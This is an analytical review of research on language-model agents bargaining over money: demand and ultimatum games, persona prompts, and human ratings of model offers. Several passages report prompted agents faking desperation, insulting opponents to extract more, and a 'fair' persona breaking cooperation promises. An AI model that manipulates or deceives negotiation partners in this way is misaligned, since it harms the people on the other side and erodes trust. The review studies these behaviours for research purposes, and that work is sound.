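In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) had 23 open-weight models divide a dollar in pairs, covering all 276 pairings, including each model with itself. Each pair played five rounds. After each round, the players saw each other's demand and the reasoning behind it, so only the first round was without communication.

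Before the games, the researchers measured how similarly each pair of models represents the same texts internally, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with more similar representations earned more. Going from 0 to 1 would raise earnings by about 30% if similarity was measured on Wikipedia text, or by 14% to 16% if it was measured on math problems or a truthfulness test. The pairs ranged from about 0.1 to 0.9.

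The gap between the two players' demands did not significantly predict their earnings, while internal similarity still did. It therefore seems unlikely that similar models earn more just because they make similar demands. This makes sense in a demand game, where two players who both demand 70 cents get nothing. Potter and colleagues suggest that a shared understanding of words and meanings helps models cooperate. Their evidence is correlational, though, so the cause could be something else that similar models have in common, such as training data.

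*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including the two-player demand game. Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41% of the pot on average, while OpenAI's newest models demanded more. When different models played each other, average demands ranged from 32% to 51%.

Most of these averages are below half, so unclaimed money may be a bigger problem than disagreement. Two players who each demand 36% are both paid but leave 28% of the pot unclaimed. Both would earn more if they were instructed to demand exactly half. However, the averages could hide many failures. A model that demands 20% in half of the rounds and 60% in the rest averages 40%, but two such models would demand more than the whole pot whenever both demanded 60%.

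Models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma did not make smaller demands, according to Affonso. A prompt that makes a model more cooperative in general might therefore leave its demands unchanged. Affonso planned to test personality prompts but did not do so at scale.

### Unequal claims

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which they tell two language models to divide money equally, or in proportion to what they contributed, and then have the models name their demands at the same time. Such an experiment would be most useful with unequal contributions, where a precise norm should help most.

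*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a partly relevant game in which two models simultaneously say how many of 10 hats, 10 books and 10 balls they will keep. Each kind of item may be worth a different amount to each player, from 1 to 20 points, and both players know all the values. If a hat is worth 18 points to Alice and 3 to Bob, giving Alice all ten yields 180 points in total, while splitting them equally yields 105.

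The players can't fail to reach a division in this game. If their claims to an item add up to more than ten, each player receives a share proportional to their claim, so two players who both claim all ten hats get five each. A player loses nothing by asking for too much, and each model is prompted to maximize its own points. The game therefore cannot show whether a fairness norm prevents losses from incompatible demands.

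Two other studies suggest that models sometimes treat unequal players equally, though neither used a demand game. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), models with different needs could talk before dividing resources. They requested identical amounts in 12.5% of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds had a worse outcome than was possible. In a market game in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two models behaved symmetrically when their valuations differed slightly but switched abruptly to self-interested play when the difference was large. Models might therefore treat players equally when they contribute 55 and 45 dollars, but not when they contribute 90 and 10.

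Researchers could adapt the Bargaining Table to test competing norms. On a board with four discs worth 3 points each, three of them near Blue, the nearness rule gives Blue 9 points and Orange 3, while an equal division gives each 6. If both models follow the same rule, the pair earns all 12 points. If they follow different rules, they disagree about at least one disc, and their total falls to at most 7.8. Unlike in the demand game, the loss doesn't depend on which player follows which rule, because a disc that both players give away lowers their total as much as one that both claim.

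## Two prompted agents exchanging offers

When two agents can exchange offers, they can still divide the pot after a bad first demand, because either can make another proposal. In experiments that allow this, agents with fair or agreeable personas usually reach deals. Greedy agents gain from accommodating partners but often get nothing when paired with each other. Most experiments that pair personas date from 2023 and 2024 and used versions of GPT-4, while later studies mostly compare models.

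### Deals, equal deals and lost money

Papers on negotiation often merge three outcomes: whether the agents reach a deal, whether the deal is equal, and whether they lose any of the total. In the first three rows of the table, the agents divide 100 dollars. In the last row, they divide a book and a hat. Ann values the book at 8 dollars and the hat at 2, while Ben values the book at 2 and the hat at 8.

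| Outcome | Deal? | Equal? | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets $50 and Ben gets $50 | Yes | Yes | None |
| Ann gets $83 and Ben gets $17 | Yes | No | None |
| They run out of time | No | Yes, at zero | $100 of $100 |
| Ann gets the hat and Ben gets the book | Yes | Yes, at $2 each | $12 of $16 |

If the pot is fixed and players lose no money by delaying, every deal divides the whole pot, so the share of money lost equals the share of negotiations that fail. In Guo's five-round experiment, two selfish GPT-4 players agreed almost as often as two fair ones, so the fairness prompts saved hardly any money and mainly changed who got it.

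### Fair and greedy pairs

Sreedhar and Chilton (2024), in *Simulating Human Strategic Behavior*, also had pairs of GPT-4 agents play five rounds of the ultimatum game, with a new dollar in each round. Each agent had a biography that the other agent could not see, with a line such as "Proposer is greedy". The agents wrote a strategy before playing. Each pairing played ten games.

The paper reports how many games fitted the pattern that the researchers expected from studies of people, but not how many deals each pairing made or how it split the money. Readers can still work out some of the deal rates, because the scoring rules specify what each persona should do in the first round.

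| Proposer | Responder | First round if both stay in character | Games that fitted the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Fair | Offer of 40 to 60 cents, accepted | 10 of 10 |
| Fair | Greedy | Offer of 40 to 60 cents, rejected unless it is above 50 | 8 of 10 |
| Greedy | Fair | Offer below 50 cents, rejected if it is below 40 | 9 of 10 |
| Greedy | Greedy | Offer below 50 cents, rejected | 8 of 10 |

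All ten fair pairs must therefore have made a deal in the first round, while at least eight of the ten greedy pairs lost the first dollar. The greedy pairs together lost at least $8 of the $50 they could have earned, or 16%, even if they agreed in every later round. The results of the two mixed pairings can't be worked out this way, because they depend on the exact offer.

Guo's selfish pairs lost only 5%, probably because the two studies defined the role differently. Guo told selfish players to maximize their payoff, which is a reason to accept a low offer. Sreedhar and Chilton did not define "greedy" in the prompt, but counted a greedy responder as in character only if it insisted on more than half. A high score for the greedy pairs therefore means that they failed to agree, which makes the prompt useful for simulating greedy people but not for earning money.

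The later version of the paper, *Simulating Strategic Reasoning*, gives an example in which two fair agents agreed every time without dividing the money equally. The proposer planned to offer 50 cents at first and consider going lower later. The responder decided to accept anything from 40 cents up. The proposer offered 50 cents in the first three rounds and 40 in the last two, and the responder accepted all five offers. The proposer ended with 2.70 dollars and the responder with 2.30.

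Whenever the agents departed from the expected pattern, the cause was their strategy, not a failure to follow it. Proposers' strategies always suited their persona, though a few did not cover every case. Responders' strategies were out of character in 12.5% of the games. One greedy responder planned to accept any offer above 40 cents, and any offer at all in the final round. Taking the money and holding out for more are both greedy, an ambiguity that also affected selfish responders in one-shot games.

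Sreedhar and Chilton also asked a single copy of GPT-4 to write both players' strategies and moves. Fair pairs again matched the pattern in all ten games, but greedy pairs matched it in only one. Running two separate agents is therefore a better way to test whether greedy agents will clash.

### Ten personalities and a deadline

*LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games* (2024) comes closer to reporting what each pairing earns. It gave GPT-4 Turbo ten personalities based on high and low levels of the Big Five traits, which include agreeableness, roughly how cooperative and considerate someone is. Pairs of agents had six rounds to divide 100 dollars, and both got nothing if they didn't agree in time.

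Only 64.3% of the negotiations ended in a deal, so the agents lost more than a third of the money. Disagreeable agents took 67 or 59 dollars when they negotiated with agreeable ones, but they never reached a deal with each other. Across all partners, the agreeable agents earned the most.

Whether it pays to be disagreeable therefore depends on who else is negotiating. Suppose that a disagreeable agent always gets 63 dollars from an agreeable one (the midpoint of the two figures) and that two agreeable agents always split the money equally. If a share p of possible partners is disagreeable, the average earnings are

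- 63(1 − p) for a disagreeable agent
- 50(1 − p) + 37p for an agreeable agent

The two are equal when p is 0.26, so if more than about a quarter of partners are disagreeable, an agent earns more by being agreeable, even though it gets the smaller share whenever it meets a disagreeable one. Using 59 dollars instead of 63 lowers this threshold to 18%, and using 67 raises it to 34%. Stubborn and flexible agents face the same trade-off in theory.

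The prompt also told every agent to maximize its profit, so none was purely agreeable or disagreeable. This may help explain why so many negotiations failed. Agreeableness is also different from fairness. An agreeable agent may give up 63 dollars to avoid conflict, while an agent with a strict norm of equal division would refuse. The study is therefore better evidence of how accommodating agents fare than of how fair ones do.

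The paper also tested negotiations over several issues that the two sides valued differently. Agents agreed more often in these negotiations, and aggressive negotiators gained less. One likely reason is that each side could give way on the issue it cared less about, which is impossible when the only issue is how to divide 100 dollars.

### Insults and begging

Some prompts tell an agent how to behave toward its partner instead of what to value. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) tested two such prompts on NegotiationArena, a platform they built for negotiations between language models. In its version of the ultimatum game, Player 1 starts with 100 dollars, but both players can make offers and either can accept. If they run out of turns, both get nothing.

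Both players were GPT-4. Player 1 never had a persona, and Player 2 had one of three prompts. The default prompt had no persona, the "cunning" prompt told it to be sly and to insult and humiliate its opponent, and the "desperate" prompt told it to fake desperation and beg. Each version of Player 2 played 80 games.

With the default prompt, Player 2 never got more than half. With the cunning prompt, it got more than Player 1 in 82% of the games that didn't end in a tie. A tie could be either an equal split or a failure to agree, so this percentage doesn't show how often either happened.

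The cunning player and the default player both earned about 49 dollars on average. The default player never got more than 50 dollars in a game, so nearly all of its games must have ended in a deal at or close to an equal split. The cunning player got more than 50 dollars in some games and nothing in others.

Bianchi and colleagues do not say how often the cunning player failed to reach a deal, but we can estimate it roughly from the average payoff. If the cunning player's deals paid it 60 dollars, about 18% of the games must have failed, and Player 1 averaged about 33 dollars. If they paid it 70, 30% must have failed, and Player 1 averaged 21. In both cases the insults gained the cunning player nothing on average and cost its partner a lot of money.

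Begging seems to have worked better. Bianchi and colleagues say that pretending to be desperate could raise a player's payoff by 20% against a standard GPT-4. Player 1's prompt didn't warn it that the other player might be pretending. A partner that tries to give more to whoever needs it more has to decide whether a sad story is true, while one that always demands half has no reason to respond to it.

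### Newer models

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, repeated the NegotiationArena games without personas, using six newer models: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned an average of 83.35 dollars as Player 1 in the ultimatum game against GPT-4.1 mini. The highest average in Bianchi and colleagues' tournament was 70.60 dollars.

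GPT-4.1 mini earned at most 16.65 dollars on average, since the two payoffs cannot add up to more than 100. If failed games counted as zero, as they did in the original study, at least 83% of the games ended in a deal. The pair did fairly well at reaching agreement and avoiding lost money, but very badly on equality.

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* found the same combination on a larger scale, with more than 30 models playing three negotiation games over 5,000 times in total. More capable models raised the two sides' combined earnings and also took more from weaker opponents. A company that replaces its negotiator with a more capable model may therefore increase the combined earnings while leaving the other side worse off. Giving a model more room to reason did not reliably improve its results.

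Ríos and colleagues also looked at whether the first offer determines the final deal, this time in a game where a seller and a buyer haggle over a price. For each game, they drew a production cost for the seller and a maximum price for the buyer, then rescaled all prices so that 0 was the seller's cost and 1 was the buyer's maximum. The correlation between the opening and final prices was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, each playing against itself. Bianchi and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.72 for GPT-4.

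The paper treats this as strong evidence of anchoring, in which the first number has too much influence on later ones. But some of the correlation may come from the way prices are rescaled. Suppose every seller opens at 50 and every deal closes at 48. With a cost of 20 and a maximum of 60, these prices become 0.75 and 0.70. With a cost of 40 and a maximum of 80, they become 0.25 and 0.20. The rescaled prices rise and fall together even though the actual prices never change. This could plausibly matter here, because the sellers opened at 50 very often, whatever their costs.

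### Reasoning about fairness in repeated games

Models sometimes bring up fairness even when prompted only to earn as much as they can. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang had copies of Gemini play games in which each agent repeatedly chose a number and saw the result. The agents could respond to each other's earlier choices, much as bargainers respond to earlier offers, but they could not exchange messages or offers.

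In one game, two firms choose how much to produce, and each unit lowers the price for both. If the firms produce x₁ and x₂, the first firm earns

x₁(15 − x₁ − x₂)

If each firm maximizes its own profit, both produce 5 units and earn 25. If both cut production to 3.75, each earns about 28.1. Both agents started at 5, and in round 2 one cut its output to 4. The other then followed, and by round 5 both were producing 3.75.

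The researchers next made one agent's partner raise its output to 5.625. The agent retaliated by producing 5 units, slightly more than its profit-maximizing output of about 4.7. The extra output reduced the agent's own profit by about 0.1 and its partner's by about 1.8, so the agent gave up far less than a player who rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game. When the partner cut its output to 2.5, the agent went back to 3.75.

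Cooperation also weakened near the end of the game. In round 9 of 10, one agent raised its output to 4.5, and in the last round the other chose the quantity that maximized its own profit. If agents behave this way in negotiations, a fairness norm that depends on future retaliation will not protect anyone in a one-time deal.

Yao and colleagues describe the agents' behavior with a formula that adds two terms to an agent's own payoff π₁:

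V₁ = π₁ + θπ₂ − (γ/2)(x₁ − x₂)²

θ is the weight on the other agent's payoff, and γ is the penalty for choosing a different number from the other agent. When the first agent cut its output to 4 while its partner produced 5, the researchers calculated θ as 0.4. When it retaliated, they calculated θ as 0 and γ as 1. Each choice gives only one equation for the two unknowns, so they had to assume a value for one to find the other. The numbers are therefore a convenient description of the agents' choices and don't measure two separate motives.

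The prompts may also have produced much of this cooperation. Agents told to maximize their profit in the current round alone did not cooperate. When the prompt asked for the highest total over all rounds, the agents changed their choices slowly, and the result depended on where they started. In the other game, where agents bid for a share of a resource, the clearest cooperation came after a prompt that explained why low bids would benefit everyone and told the agents to punish a partner who exploited them. The agents' written reasoning mentions equalizing profits, but some of it repeats advice they had just received.

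### Is a fair agent easy to exploit?

An agent that starts from an equal split can lose money to one that starts from an extreme demand. Bianchi and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to split the difference between the last two offers when haggling over a price. Suppose Ben does the same when dividing 100 dollars with Ann. He proposes 50–50, she demands 90, and they settle halfway, with 70 for Ann and 30 for Ben. The compromise looks fair, but Ann gets more because she asked for more at the start.

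A fair agent can also give money away to a partner that isn't trying to exploit it. In one ultimatum game, GPT-4 proposed an equal split to GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 misunderstood the rules and suggested that both players hand over 50 dollars. GPT-4 explained the mistake and raised its offer to 60 dollars. GPT-3.5 made another impossible proposal, and GPT-4 offered 70 dollars, which GPT-3.5 eventually accepted.

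Telling an agent to look after itself may not be enough to prevent this. Bianchi and colleagues also tested buyers who valued an item at about ten times what it cost to make. In 41% of the games, the buyer answered the seller's first price with a higher offer. Adding an instruction to be self-interested made no significant difference.

A fair agent can refuse a bad offer, but models do not always do so. GPT-4 accepted nearly every positive offer in the classic ultimatum game, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned the game by name. In a version with one more turn, where the player with the final decision still chose between some money and nothing, GPT-4 became less likely to accept as the offer got smaller. An owner who wants an agent to turn down unfair offers should therefore test it in the exact format it will face, because a small change in the rules can affect whether it refuses.

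Rejecting offers also has to raise a responder's earnings, and in Guo's experiment it apparently did not. A responder's average earnings equal the average offer minus the rejection rate times the average rejected offer. Guo's selfish proposers offered fair responders 30.90 dollars on average, and the responders rejected 17.8% of the offers. If we assume the rejected offers averaged 25 dollars, the fair responders earned 30.90 − 0.178 × 25, or about 26.50 dollars per round. By the same calculation, selfish responders earned about 27.40 dollars.

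The fair responders received slightly better offers but lost the gain by rejecting more of them. Their refusals mostly hurt the proposers, who earned about 56 dollars per round instead of 68. A selfish proposer that could choose its partners would have a reason to avoid fair responders, but a responder's owner would have no financial reason to prefer a fair one. The rough estimates from Ferraz and colleagues' one-shot decisions suggest the same.

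An agent may do better if it is firm but rejects fewer offers. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (2025), Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues compared nine versions of language models and some simpler programs in negotiations over items that the two sides valued differently. They treated the choice of negotiator as a move in a larger game and looked for its equilibria. They also measured the total value the agents obtained and whether either side would have preferred the other's share.

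A simple program that bargained rigidly exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the hardest to exploit, and they also achieved the best balance between total value and fairness. This suggests that an agent can protect itself and still reach fair outcomes. But the study measured how fair the divisions were, not whether the agents intended to be fair. An agent that refuses to let a greedy partner take most of the items will produce a more equal division even if it cares only about its own share.

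The prompts in this study contained different amounts of strategic advice, and agents given more advice made fewer blatant mistakes. For a fair agent, this advice could include the lowest share it should accept and a warning not to raise its own offer just because the partner is confused or upset. A minimum of 40% would have kept GPT-4 from ending up with 30 dollars in the game against GPT-3.5, but a partner that noticed the minimum could still have offered exactly 40%.

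An outside party could also enforce the norm, so that the agent offered the smaller share would not have to give up a deal to do so. The models that Liu and colleagues tested as onlookers readily punished unequal divisions. However, the experiment fixed the divisions in advance, so it could not show whether a greedy agent would ask for less if it knew an onlooker was watching.

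## What people expect of a model that divides money for them

A model told only to "be fair" may not follow the norm the prompt's writer had in mind, so the writer has to choose one. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah found that several leading models, when told to allocate resources fairly, tended to raise the total benefit rather than share it equally. Knowing what people find acceptable when a model acts for someone helps the writer choose a norm.

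### Rating a model's offers and refusals

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, ran two experiments in which participants rated how socially appropriate different actions were, on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Participants earned a bonus if their answer to a randomly chosen question matched the most common answer in their group. This rewarded them for reporting what they thought others found appropriate, which might differ from their own opinion.

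In the first experiment, a representative sample of 1,153 people in the UK rated all eleven ways a dictator could split £10 in whole pounds. For half the participants, the dictator was a person who chose the split, and for the other half, that person had delegated the decision to a language model. Participants received £0.75, plus a possible £0.50 bonus.

The second experiment used the ultimatum game, with similar pay and a representative sample of 1,505 people in the United States. They rated how appropriate it was to reject each offer. For one group, both players were people. For another, a model made the offer on someone's behalf, and for the third, a model decided whether to accept.

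The table shows how much the average rating changed when a model replaced a person. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and neighboring answers are 0.67 apart. Bold marks statistically significant changes.

| Amount given or offered, out of 10 | Giving this amount, model as dictator | Rejecting this offer, model as proposer | Rejecting this offer, model as responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **−0.10** | −0.09 | −0.11 |
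| 1 | **−0.13** | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| 2 | **−0.17** | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| 3 | **−0.18** | +0.01 | −0.06 |
| 4 | **−0.21** | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| 5 | **−0.20** | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| 6 | **−0.12** | **+0.12** | +0.05 |
| 7 | **−0.10** | **+0.12** | +0.01 |
| 8 | −0.06 | **+0.15** | +0.02 |
| 9 | −0.05 | **+0.17** | 0.00 |
| 10 | +0.07 | **+0.17** | −0.01 |

In the dictator game, people rated the equal split highest whether a person or a model chose it. But they rated the model lower than the person for every gift from £0 to £7. The differences were modest, at most about a third of a step on the rating scale.

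Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people disapprove more of a low offer when a model makes it. Scores fell more for gifts below half than for gifts above half when a model made the decision, but the equal split, which is not a low offer, also scored 0.20 lower. Some participants may have disapproved of delegating the decision at all, in which case no fairness instruction would fully satisfy them.

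People sometimes judge AI less harshly than they judge humans. HKUST (2026), a university in Hong Kong, describes experiments in which people more readily accepted unfavorable decisions as fair when AI made them, because they saw AI as more impartial. A model that divides money on behalf of one of the two players is not impartial, which may explain why people judge it more harshly.

People seem to find it as acceptable for a model to enforce a fairness norm in the ultimatum game as for a person to do so. Niszczota and Antoniou expected people to object when a model rejected a person's offer, since people tend to think of machines as tools that should accept whatever they get. But the ratings did not differ significantly between models and people at any offer.

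They also expected people to find it more acceptable to reject a low offer if a model had made it, but this was wrong too. According to the paper's abstract, rejecting offers from machines is more appropriate, yet this holds only for offers above half.

Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people dislike seeing a model give away its user's money. If it offers 8 out of 10, the user keeps only 2. The worry is realistic because some models offer more than half when they play for themselves, although Araujo and Uhlig found that several offer much less when they advise a human. One weakness of this explanation is that rejecting the offer doesn't protect the user, who then loses the remaining 2 as well. Participants may instead have thought that such a generous offer was a mistake.

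### Ratings compared with choices

People who reject an offer of 8 pounds lose 8 pounds, but they lose nothing by rating a rejection as appropriate. Niszczota and Antoniou cite a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people played a repeated ultimatum game and rejected low offers more often, and high offers less often, when the offers came from an AI. In the ratings, an AI proposer made no difference for low offers, and rejecting high offers was rated more appropriate when they came from an AI. In a 2003 experiment by Sanfey and colleagues, people minded low offers from a computer less than low offers from a person. These studies used different machines and rules, so it is hard to say how much of the conflict comes from asking for ratings instead of having people play.

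The participants were also onlookers who weren't choosing a model to handle their own money, and people can approve of a rule without wanting to be bound by it. Niszczota and Antoniou mention a 2016 study in which people agreed that a self-driving car should sacrifice its driver if this saved more lives, but did not want to own such a car. Someone might likewise rate an equal split as the most appropriate and still prefer a model that keeps 70% for them.

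### Cooperating with a fair persona

Other researchers have tested whether people treat a model better if it has a fair persona. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes in full an experiment on this with over 1,100 participants, which the survey by Feng and colleagues cites. The game was a prisoner's dilemma, so the players had no pot to divide. Each cell shows the participant's points, then the partner's.

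| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Participant cooperates | 70, 70 | 10, 80 |
| Participant defects | 80, 10 | 40, 40 |

The 1,152 participants were students in three Chinese cities. Each played ten rounds, with a new partner every time, and the pair exchanged messages before choosing. The partners were either other students or GPT-4 with a cooperative, fair or selfish persona. Half of the participants knew whether their partner was human or machine, and the others knew only that it could be either. The results were similar in both groups.

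The "fair" persona in the preprint *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) had the goal of maximizing its own payoff. It also cared about fairness, but the prompt told it to put its own "feelings and benefits" ahead of its partner's. This is closer to a self-interested person with a conscience than to a strict rule of equal division.

Participants who knew they were playing a machine cooperated about as often with the fair persona as participants in the human group did with each other. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative persona and about a full standard deviation less with the selfish one.

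A model's promise to cooperate was not enough to secure people's cooperation. The first version of *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (2024) reports that all three personas declared an intention to cooperate in at least 99% of cases, compared with 83% for people. The selfish persona often did not cooperate afterwards. The fair persona reached an agreement to cooperate in 87.5% of its games, more than any other kind of partner. Participants broke these agreements more often than those with people, but less often than those with the other two personas.

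Surprisingly, people cooperated less with a partner that always cooperated than with the fair persona. Neither fear of being cheated nor greed alone can explain this. If a partner cooperates with probability q, a participant gains 10q + 30(1 − q) points by defecting rather than cooperating. That is 10 points against a partner that always cooperates and more against one that sometimes defects, so people had more to gain by defecting against the fair persona.

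Wang and colleagues suggest that people like to cooperate with partners who are willing to cooperate but won't do so unconditionally. They found that participants who expected other participants to cooperate were more likely to cooperate. Those who met the fair persona expected the most cooperation from others. But the researchers asked about these expectations after the game, so participants may have based them partly on their own choices.

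Of the three personas, people cooperated most with the fair one, which occasionally broke a promise. The fair persona also differed from the others in its messages and reasoning, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are correlational, so the result doesn't show that a company should make its agents break promises.

The stakes were also small. A participant who defected against a cooperator gained 10 points, or 0.6 yuan (less than 10 US cents), so following a norm cost little. Real money makes such an experiment better than a questionnaire, but the experiment can't show whether someone would pass up 60,000 yuan for the same reason.

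Rewards and punishments, like personas, can encourage people to cooperate with machines. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues had nearly 2,000 people play a repeated game about contributing to a shared fund. Letting players reward each other, or letting them punish each other, increased cooperation with partners they assumed to be machines. Players cooperated as much with these partners as with assumed humans only when they could do both.

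### Similar totals, different conduct

A model that earns as much as a person would may still bargain in a way the person would not want. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and specialized Bayesian agents in the same game, in which groups of three traded colored chips. Everyone valued a green chip at 50 cents, but each player had private values between 10 cents and a dollar for the other colors. Each player proposed three trades, which the other two could accept or refuse.

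The researchers first ran the game with 216 people, who could keep what they gained from one of their two games. They then gave the same starting chips and values to groups of models and groups of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent keeps track of which values the other players might have and rules some out each time a player accepts or refuses a trade. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

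The table shows the version with three colors. It gives total gains as a share of the most the group could have earned without making anyone worse off.

| Players | Total gains | Typical proposal | Typical response |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | About as many chips offered as requested | More refusals than among models |
| GPT-4o | 62% | More chips offered than requested | Usually accepted |
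| Bayesian agents | Nearly 80% | Fewer chips offered than requested | Often refused |

Gemini 1.5 Pro, the other language model, earned less than people did. GPT-4o earned as much as they did, but some of its proposals would have lost it money. This did not show up in the total because a concession only moves money to another player, and in a group where everyone makes concessions, each player also receives them. GPT-4o might have lost heavily against Bayesian agents, but Qian and colleagues never mixed different kinds of player in one group.

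People's one-for-one trades don't necessarily divide the gains equally, even though they look fair. Suppose Ann and Ben both value a green chip at 50 cents, and Ann trades Ben a blue chip that she values at 20 cents for a green one. She gains 30 cents. Ben gains 40 cents if he values the blue chip at 90 cents, but only 5 if he values it at 55. Neither player can check whether the gains are equal, because the values are private. Both can count chips, which may be why people traded one for one.

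Profit was the goal people mentioned most often afterwards, in 112 responses compared with 56 for collaboration, so balanced trades may have been partly a way to avoid refusal. Qian and colleagues recommend checking how an agent bargains as well as what it earns, and whether its behavior matches the intentions and risk tolerance of the person it represents. Both language models date from 2024, so newer ones may bargain differently.

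### The user's interest and the shared norm

Someone who has a model negotiate for them may want the best deal it can get, but a fairness norm works only if both sides limit their demands.

There is a good case for putting Ann first, because the model is dividing her money and she may need it more than the other side does. The other side can also use its own agent. An agent that makes concessions unprompted, as GPT-4o did, gives away Ann's money without her agreement, and a stubborn opponent can exploit a fair agent. The ratings of offers above half also suggest that people don't expect a model to be generous at its user's expense.

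The case for the norm is that Ann will sometimes be the responder. By rough estimates from Ferraz and colleagues' 40-euro game, she averages 14.80 euros when all proposers are selfish and 19.45 when all are fair, assuming that responders are fair and she is equally likely to play either role. But by the same estimates, she earns 1.50 more as a proposer if her own agent is selfish, whatever other people's agents do. Each user therefore has a reason to abandon a norm that benefits them all.

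The conflict is sharper when the other side will accept almost anything than when it will insist on half. In the demand game, for example, if the other side is sure to demand half, Ann can do no better than demand half herself. Repeated dealings can also soften the conflict. Wang and colleagues mention that agents made by Pactum already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart. A supplier who feels cheated may ask for more next time or stop selling to Walmart, so restraint could pay even for a user who cares only about profit.

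Ann could tell her agent to limit its demands only as long as the other side does. This protects her from the greediest opponents, but only if the agent can distinguish greed from a different idea of fairness. A marketplace or developer that supplies both agents could avoid this problem by giving them the same rule, but it would have to choose which one. If Ann contributed 70 dollars and Ben 30, proportional shares would give her 20 dollars more than equal shares, so each user would have a reason to lobby for a different rule. Niszczota and Antoniou did not ask about unequal contributions, so their ratings can't settle that dispute.
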